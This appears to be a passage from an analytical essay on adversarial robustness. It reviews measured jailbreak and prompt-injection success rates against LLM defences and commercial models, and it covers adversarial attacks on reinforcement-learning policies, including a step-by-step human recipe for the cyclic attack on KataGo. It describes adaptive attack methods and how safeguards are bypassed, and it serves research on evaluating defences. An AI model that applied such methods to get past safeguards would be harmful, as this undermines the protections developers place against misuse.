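An early defence targeted a single narrow behaviour. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, trained a filter to reject story continuations in which somebody got hurt. They had people search for injuries that the filter missed and retrained it on the results. Afterwards people took about twice as long to find each failure, but they still found some.

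Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve later defences to see whether they did better. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had mostly tested against fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose search methods not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tailored an attack to each defence, using search methods that improve the attack based on the defended system's responses. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

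| Approach | Defence | Aimed at | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | over 95% |
| | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| | StruQ | Prompt injection | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
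| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector | Prompt injection | over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Prompt injection | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | every case tested |
| | MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Those figures were almost useless for predicting how well the defences would handle new attacks. The result for MELON assumes an attacker who knows how it works, but the search still succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge.

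On a subset of scenarios that both attacked, the human contestants together succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Against image classifiers, algorithms do better than people, because a simple gradient attack finds errors that no person could find by hand. Gradients are a poor guide for attacking language models because text consists of discrete words, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. As a result, a language model's score against an automated attack is a much looser upper limit on its robustness than a classifier's score on RobustBench.

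The failure of the trained defences is consistent with earlier results on images. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training has worked on images only when new attacks were generated throughout training, as in Madry and colleagues' method. The three trained defences in the table learned from attacks prepared with simple rules and modest optimisation.

These results are stronger evidence that a determined attacker can break the defences than that a moderately resourced one can. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves plenty of computing and did not try to measure how much a successful attack needs. Their attacks on filters also used the filter's confidence score, which a customer would not normally see. Most of these tests took one defence at a time, whereas commercial developers combine several layers. Nasr and colleagues report that combining filters did not stop their attacks,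 but a company that monitors its traffic and repairs each weakness is still a harder target than a published program.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR AI tested commercial models with their filters in place. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report Gleave co-wrote, breaks known jailbreaks into 67 components, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the team tested 1,500 of these combinations. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together the other 500. The team fixed every combination in advance and did not adjust any in response to a model's answers.

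They applied these combinations to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half the requests ask for technical information that has little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain. With a threshold this high, a few lucky answers or a few requests that are less harmful than they look cannot decide the result.

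Trying every combination in full on four models would have taken more than two million tests, so the team screened the combinations in stages. A combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, before the team tested it on all 72. The screening probably discarded few real universal jailbreaks. A combination with a 75% chance of success on each request, independently of the others, would fail the first stage less than 3% of the time.

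The automatic scoring is a larger source of error. Three automated judges had to agree that an answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful content. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked every time would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology, where the judges missed a third, it would score about 67% and not qualify. The misses are probably not spread evenly, since an older model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

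| Model | Developer | Random (of 1,000) | Expert-chosen (of 500) | Total | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |

The cost is what an attacker with FAR AI's software would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search. If testing a combination costs $c$ and a share $q$ of combinations work, the expected cost is roughly $c/q$, though the published estimates also correct for redundant combinations. About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5 and one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates the cost for Grok at $24 in cybersecurity alone.

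For the two models on which no tested combination worked, $q$ is unknown, so the figure is a statistical lower bound. At 95% confidence, 1,000 failures are compatible with three or four combinations in every 1,000 working. The bound depends on how many combinations FAR AI tested and what each query cost, as well as on the strength of the model. If FAR AI had tested 10,000 random combinations and found none that worked, the bound would have been about ten times higher. The real cost of a random search could be slightly more than $14,000, or the search might never succeed.

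On the weaker models, the share of combinations that worked was much higher when an expert chose them, rising from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5. Even the expert's combinations all failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology jailbreaks that the red-teamer found in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks as before, or more, in each of the other four domains. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best models to more than a year of work on layered defences, and FAR AI argues in its announcement that every weakness it found belongs to a class of attack with a known remedy. If so, defensive work has been effective against known attacks, which one would not expect from a blunt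 reading of premise 2.

### Experts who adapt

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6's safeguards before release, as OpenAI confirms in the system card. Its experts often needed only hours to find them. Some of the jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks in which the model acted with little supervision, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them, and they did not appear to make the model less skilled. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that the Institute reported, but the Institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

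Tests of GPT-5.5 had the same two results. FAR AI found no universal jailbreak, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the Institute found one that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied.

Both findings can be true because the two groups tested different things. FAR AI checked whether any of 1,500 combinations of known techniques still worked, and OpenAI can study the same techniques and defend against them. The Institute's experts designed attacks for the specific system and could change their approach after each failure. Unlike customers, they could also read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, which is a generous form of grey-box access. The timing also differed, since FAR AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol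 in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on the weaknesses reported before the launch.

GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker, despite FAR AI's result. A criminal with an ordinary account might have needed more time than the Institute did, or might have failed.

Other models show how much a fixed test can miss. *aiXamine* (2026), an automated benchmark, scores resistance out of 100 on two sets of direct jailbreaks and on PAIR, an attack that adapts to the target. Grok 4.1 scored 99 and 97 on the direct sets but 38 on PAIR, and Gemini 3 scored 95 and 96 but 20 on PAIR. GPT-5 dropped less, to 75, and Claude 4.5 hardly at all, to 96. Four of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, including a small one, scored 98 or 99 on PAIR. But PAIR is only one automated attack, and a person who tries several approaches may well find a jailbreak that it misses.

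OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 was far larger. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI processor, or about 80 years on a single one. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks of which GPT-5.6 Sol normally solves 83.6%. With the jailbreak and with OpenAI's blocking safeguards turned off, the model solved 83.0%, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks, and could complete none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

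The last figure applies to that one attack. Four private firms also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with everything they reported before launch. Still, the Institute's experts bypassed the safeguards in every round. Developers can evidently repair jailbreaks one at a time, but the number of repairs does not show how many weaknesses remain.

### How long experts need

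In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the Institute, Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes, using a public attack they already knew. The newer one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, but they had still broken every model they had tried.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Davies calls the measure rough. It depends on who is attacking and what they have learned from earlier models, so the same team's times may understate how much the defences improved. The Institute still often needed only hours with GPT-5.6, which gives no sign of another fortyfold increase, but the comparison is loose because the Institute had access to OpenAI's safeguards.

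Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with the biological misuse its developer had worked hardest to prevent, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about half an hour to five hours. Davies had seen much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change directly, since those attackers can simply remove the safeguards.

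This pattern is some evidence against the view that adversarial failures are a symptom of incompetence. If general intelligence made models robust, the same model should be similarly hard to jailbreak on every subject. Davies attributes the gains mainly to targeted work by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra training. In a competition the Institute ran with the security firm Gray Swan, models that did better on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, were only slightly harder to attack. OpenAI's tests also fit his account, since GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, though it was more capable. Controlled scaling experiments are a better test of what size and skill contribute to robustness, because commercial models differ in too many ways at once.

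### Prompt injection against agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by browsing the web, editing files or sending messages. An attacker may have inserted instructions into any page or file it reads. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that the success rates of such attacks fell during 2025. OpenAI's tests show a similar improvement. In a test covering search and calls to other software, scores rose from 0.42 out of 1 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

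A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in Gray Swan's test got past that model 4.7% of the time. Repeated attempts raised the success rate to 33.6% after ten tries and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, those rates would be 38% and 99%. The shortfall suggests that they were not, probably because some situations were easy to exploit while in others all hundred tries failed.

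An attack's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface and had extra time to reason, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

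Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the figures for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports those for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. All four figures are results on Gray Swan benchmarks.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
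| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The two companies may not have used the same version of the test, so comparisons within each company are more reliable than comparisons between them. Astra faced 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions. Nobody designed these attacks specifically to defeat Astra, so an attacker who adapts to it would probably succeed more often.

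OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, a language model that learns by reinforcement to attack other models. This resembles the adversarial training that worked for images. When GPT-Red attacked through third-party content, Astra resisted 99.79% of its attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a model may learn to resist only the particular attacker it trained against. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is at most about 3%, whether or not the attempts are independent. The rate for Gray Swan's attacks was nearly three times that. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but much, though not all, of the improvement seems to carry over to other attackers.

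Anthropic's best result is for agents that browse the web, where no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what such an agent encounters, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Anthropic had earlier measured a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. It called that a meaningful risk and added that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection". Even a small rate can produce many victims, because an attacker can put the same text on many pages where thousands of agents may read it.

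A low attack success rate on a public benchmark deserves suspicion. VentureBeat noted that LlamaFirewall, a set of filters from Meta, cut attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. On the same benchmark, Nasr and colleagues found that attack success against defences rose from about 1% to more than 95% once the attacker adapted.

### Whether every system still breaks

GPT-6 Astra is the most serious challenge to premise 1 so far. It is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" in cybersecurity, the company's highest capability level, so OpenAI had strong reasons to protect it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms then attacked the model and its filters together, with some information about which safeguards had blocked them. They found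 no jailbreak that both got round OpenAI's policies and left the model's skill intact.

OpenAI's own searches uncovered new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. One part of its automated testing used about 200,000 processor-hours, and its attackers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any deep-learning model, and it describes its goal as making them take considerable time and effort to find.

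This robustness made Astra slightly less useful. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological security, tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Astra still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, though SecureBio had noted when testing the earlier model that such answers vary in how risky they are.

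Premise 1 still holds for most uses of most models, and breaking the system takes little money or time. An attacker with the right software can expect to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about the price of a meal for two, and the Institute's experts needed ten minutes for requests that a developer had not specially protected. The premise is less certain when the best-defended closed models are asked about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Skilled attackers with privileged access have broken such models as recently as GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's own testers broke Astra before its release. But premise 1 concerns a moderately resourced attacker, who cannot see how the filters label each attempt and may lose an account for trying. We cannot tell from FAR AI's estimate of more than $14,000 how much such an attacker would have to spend, because the estimate assumes a random search through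 known techniques.

Premise 2 needs a similar qualification. Defensive work has not ended the vulnerability, but in one comparison it multiplied the time experts needed to find a jailbreak by 40 within six months, a much faster improvement than any on RobustBench. It did so by concentrating on a few dangerous subjects, which gives some support to the critic who expects developers to protect the highest-stakes decisions. That support is limited because experts could still get past the defenses on those subjects in several hours.

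## Reinforcement learning and the defeat of superhuman Go programs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to earn more reward in future. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play board games better than any person, which makes them a good test of premise 3, that superhuman skill does not remove the vulnerability.

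### Attacks on weaker agents

The first attacks treated a policy much like an image classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used the one-step gradient attack to alter the screen images that agents relied on to play four Atari video games. Changing each pixel value by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut an agent's score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of one level in the usual image format, so it disappears when a computer saves the picture, and an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the program. Agents trained with three different learning algorithms were all vulnerable.

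Kos and Song found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) that gradient-based changes were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise. They also made the attack more efficient by choosing which frames to alter based on the agent's estimate of how well the game was going. Agents they retrained on attacked frames resisted changes both larger and smaller than those used in retraining, but only under the same one-step attack, which is weaker than the iterated one.

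These attackers controlled the victim's inputs directly. A rival in a game can influence what the victim observes only through its own behavior. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested whether this was enough to defeat a victim, using contests between simulated humanoid robots. The victims had learned by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. The adversaries won reliably, though their movements looked random and uncoordinated. The activations inside the victim's network were very different from those in a normal contest, which suggests that the odd movements were adversarial inputs. Further training protected a victim against one adversary, but Gleave and colleagues could repeat the attack and find another that won.

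Their adversaries did better when the victim's observations contained more numbers. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a simpler setting, in which a robot had to move two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moved around nearby. One adversary learned to loiter near a corner, and the robot froze. However, the robot had trained only alongside a human who acted at random, so it may never have learned to work around a person with a purpose.

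None of these results tests premise 3, because the simulated robots were not better than people at their tasks. Someone who thinks incompetence causes adversarial failures could accept all of these results.

### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact measure of how badly a fixed strategy can do. Let $v(b,\sigma)$ be the average payoff to an opponent who plays strategy $b$ against the fixed strategy $\sigma$, and let $v^*$ be the opponent's payoff when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of $\sigma$ is

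$$\varepsilon(\sigma)=\max_b v(b,\sigma)-v^*.$$

A strategy $b$ that achieves the maximum is a best response. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses this measure for Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, which is small enough for a computer to find the best response to any strategy exactly. One test opponent in the paper raises far too often and has an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard unit of betting).

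Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute a best response to a Go program. Researchers can instead train an adversary $a$ and measure how well it does. Since $a$ is only one of the strategies that the maximum covers,

$$v(a,\sigma)-v^*\le\varepsilon(\sigma).$$

The adversary's result is therefore a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, and it may be a loose one. The program that Caen and colleagues trained to exploit its opponents won 0.84 big blinds per hand from an opponent that raises too often, about two-thirds of what a best response would win. It lost 0.17 per hand to another opponent, which calls too often and has an exploitability of 0.23, so that match alone would not have revealed the opponent's weakness. The program had not trained against these particular opponents, so an adversary trained against a single victim should come closer to the victim's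 true exploitability, but there is no guarantee how close.

Suppose a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the two sides play each colour equally often. Then $v^*$ is 0.5, and an adversary that wins 97.3% of its games shows that its victim's exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. High exploitability is unsurprising in itself, because the best Go programs are still far from perfect and a perfect player would probably expose it too. It becomes interesting when the adversary takes much less compute to train than the victim and plays badly against everyone else.

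### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The search starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It evaluates that position with the network and adds it to the tree. On the way down, whenever it is KataGo's turn at a position $x$, the search follows the move to the position $c$ that maximises

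$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c\mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined from $c$ onwards, $\pi$ is the policy output, $S$ is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. At the opponent's turns, the search reverses this rule and assumes that the opponent picks whatever is worst for KataGo. Visits are the number of positions searched before each move, and KataGo tends to play the move that received the most visits.

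KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its policy output learned to match the moves that the search chose, and its value output learned to predict the winner. As the network improved, the search improved too and provided better examples to learn from. Wang and colleagues estimate that this training would have taken at least 15,881 days on a single V100, a graphics processor then common in AI training.

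"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates KataGo's strength on the Elo scale, on which the top-ranked human then stood at 3,845. Without search, KataGo rates about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With search, it becomes superhuman at a little over 128 visits per move, and at 512 it rates about 4,500.

Self-play training gave reasons to expect KataGo to be robust as well as strong. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Even imperfect self-play should find and remove easy weaknesses, because each copy of the program is rewarded for exploiting the other.

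### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues changed self-play by freezing KataGo and training only the adversary, using only the adversary's own turns, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary started with random weights and a small network, which needs about one forty-eighth as much computation as KataGo's network to evaluate a position.

Second, they changed the adversary's search. Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the program does, which would be wrong here. In the modified search, the adversary uses the formula above at its own turns. At KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a move from the policy output, which requires grey-box access. This models KataGo as playing without search, so it underestimates the real opponent. A more accurate version also simulates KataGo's search, but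 that multiplies the computation by the number of visits simulated.

Third, they used a curriculum of stronger and stronger victims. A random player would lose every game against the full KataGo and learn little about how to win. For their main attack, they began with an early version of KataGo's network and moved to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest network without search, they increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits.

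### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and the group's stones then come off the board. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both players pass in a row.

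Under the computer rules Wang and colleagues used, a player scores one point for each crossing their stones occupy and one for each empty crossing in a region that touches only their stones. Neither player scores for an empty region that touches both colours.

The first adversary exploited this last rule. It secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and left a few stray stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could have captured them, but its network rated the game as won, so it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Because of the stray stones, most of KataGo's area counted for neither player, and the adversary won with its corner. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5%,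 but it lost 247 of them.

Some Go players objected that this was a trick of the scoring rules. Two human players would agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. Perhaps KataGo passed because it had learned to play by human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and the rules used in the attack were at least as common in its training as any others. So KataGo made a real mistake under rules it had trained on. Still, the pass attack is weak evidence for premise 3 because it stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits, which is well short of superhuman strength.

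The team then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. When they repeated the whole attack on that version, they found a more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The second adversary wins by capturing a large group of stones. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives the method as a recipe for strong human players:

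1. Build a small group, with just enough room to survive, inside an area that KataGo controls.
2. Let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones link up in a ring.
3. Loosely surround the ring from outside.
4. Fill the ring's liberties. KataGo usually plays elsewhere and does not rescue the ring.
5. Capture the ring, which is so large that its loss decides the game.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game. The adversary played poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began to encircle KataGo's ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that any human of its usual strength would find trivial. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

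The ring itself seems to cause the error. When the researchers changed one or two stones to break the ring, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the safety of every group and the best next move stayed the same.

The objection about scoring does not apply to this attack, because the adversary captures stones that would be lost under any rules. The results are also rarely close in the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Against a patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary won by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost twice, by 155.5 and 231.5. Its losses are so large because it gives up most of the board to set the trap and has almost nothing if the trap fails.

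The table gives its results against the unpatched KataGo. The adversary itself used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Fifty games is a small sample, so the true rate at 10 million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits already take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, each taken from the last point where it could still have won. With 1 billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

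Training this adversary took about 2,223 days of V100 time, or 14.0% of the computing used for KataGo. An earlier version that had used 7.6% already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. But after 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating KataGo without search while its win rate at 4,096 visits was near zero. It continued to struggle against search until nearly 500 million of its 545 million steps. A team that stopped at 400 million could easily have concluded that search made KataGo robust, when its results would only have given a lower bound on KataGo's vulnerability.

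### Transfer to other programs and to human players

Finding the weakness took a lot of computation, but people can now exploit it with almost none. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the method from the adversary's game records. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another leading program, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The method still requires skill at Go, and a beginner who could beat the adversary would probably not be able to carry out its attack.

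The adversary program did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of theirs, which put it at a further disadvantage. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers argues that even 3.5% is remarkable, because a player who won that often against the top-ranked human would be among the best 250 players in the world, while this adversary loses to weak amateurs.

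### Why one rating is not enough

The Elo system gives each player a number and predicts results from the differences. If a player wins a share $p$ of games against an opponent, the implied difference in rating is

$$r_A-r_B=400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 Elo points. KataGo rates about 4,500 at 512 visits and higher at 4,096, so the adversary should rate above 5,100, far beyond any human. But beginners beat the adversary and lose to KataGo, so no single set of ratings can fit all three results.

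Some researchers had expected such circles to disappear at high levels of play. Wang and colleagues cite a study which argued that results in real games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. Their own adversaries are a counterexample. As the pass adversary trained against the newest KataGo network, its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to about 22%. It was adapting to how the newest network played, and the older network played differently.

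An Elo rating summarises a player's results against the opponents it has faced, so it measures average-case performance. A program can gain hundreds of points by beating ordinary opponents more often, yet could still lose nearly every game to an opponent it has never faced.

### Whether KataGo was superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program that strong amateurs can beat is not superhuman. A commenter objected that the humans had only carried out a strategy found with roughly a tenth of the computing used to create KataGo. The author replied that if a chess player studies an opponent's games with a computer, finds a winning line and plays it, the player has won the match, not the computer. Players win by knowing things their opponents do not, and the source of that knowledge does not change the result.

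The commenter countered that if someone trained against a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen for millions of games, it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten him. The essay's author replied that Carlsen would not have a flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. That is plausible, but nobody can test it on Carlsen. A human champion would also learn from a few strange defeats, whereas KataGo's weights were fixed throughout. Wang and colleagues chose a fixed victim because companies commonly deploy models with fixed weights.

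The disagreement is mostly about what "superhuman" means. If it means better than the best humans on average, KataGo qualifies. The evidence for its rating is somewhat indirect, since it starts from ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins against four top professionals and then compares programs on the assumption that results are transitive. But there is little doubt that the conclusion holds for ordinary opponents. If "superhuman" also requires that no human can exploit the program, KataGo doesn't qualify, but then premise 3 is false by definition and provides no information about risk. In practice, developers would judge a system by its ordinary performance. KataGo passed every such test for three years, so under the stricter definition nobody could have known that it was not superhuman until somebody attacked it.

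### Whether Go is a special case

The defeated programs all have similar designs. They learned by self-play, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, and use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that such networks count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone, and that in a large ring they count the same liberties repeatedly. In his comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he reports that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudge rings. He did not know whether a transformer, the type of network behind language models, would do the same. Because the Go programs are so similar, their shared weakness is less evidence about other systems than the same weakness in several different designs would be.

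A separate team, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), attacked AlphaZero in *Approximate Exploitability*. They trained an adversary by a similar method, with a search that uses the opponent's policy. They first checked the method on small games, where its results converged to the exact exploitability. According to Wang and colleagues, the adversary won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. This victim was weaker than KataGo at its best. Its strength ranged from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above all of them, depending on the comparison. The result shows that KataGo was not the only vulnerable Go program, but both programs played the same game and were trained in the same style.

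Poker provides the most direct reason to doubt that all superhuman programs share the problem. Some poker programs that have beaten top professionals use counterfactual regret minimisation, which approaches an equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting a strategy towards the choices that would have done better. In Leduc hold'em, Caen and colleagues used this method to reduce exploitability to less than a millionth of a big blind per hand. For some other variants, researchers have used search to find lower bounds on exploitability, so the programs may be more exploitable than those bounds show. Counterfactual regret minimisation is difficult to scale to games like Go, though Wang and colleagues note that related techniques have scaled to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger tree of possible games than Go.

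The poker results are consistent with premise 3, which is only that superhuman skill is not enough to remove the vulnerability. KataGo's defeat is sufficient to establish that. But the poker programs are designed to approach an equilibrium, whereas KataGo's developers had to hope that self-play would lead to one. This difference suggests that robustness depends on what a training method is designed to achieve as well as on how much skill it produces. For forecasting, a successful attack on a superhuman program with a different design, in chess or poker for example, would be stronger evidence than the defeat of another Go program.

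## Attempts to make a superhuman Go program robust

The cyclic attack might have exposed an ordinary bug that nobody had fixed. KataGo's developers had not designed the program to withstand an opponent trained solely to beat it, and the pass attack failed as soon as researchers changed when KataGo may pass. If the cyclic flaw were as easy to fix, it would be weak evidence that future superhuman systems will be vulnerable, because their developers could fix such flaws too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested three defences and then attacked each one.

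The researchers defending KataGo expected Go to favour the defender. KataGo is far better at Go than any human. An attacker can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, a much narrower choice than someone writing to a chatbot has. Go is also zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so in principle a program need not give up any playing strength to become robust. The researchers also knew which attack they had to stop. People who understand the cyclic attack can easily teach a novice to defend against it, so a superhuman program should be able to learn the same defence.

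### Three standards of robustness

Researchers can measure an image classifier's robustness with a norm ball, but Go has no agreed equivalent. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards.

A program is human-robust if it never loses through a blunder that a person would have avoided. The precise definition involves an imaginary observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally have achieved a substantially better result. The observer chooses when to hand over a decision because nobody could expect the person to know when a superhuman program is about to blunder. The word "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. Some beginners, for example, rush to capture stones that the opponent can no longer save, which wastes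 moves but sometimes defeats a trap.

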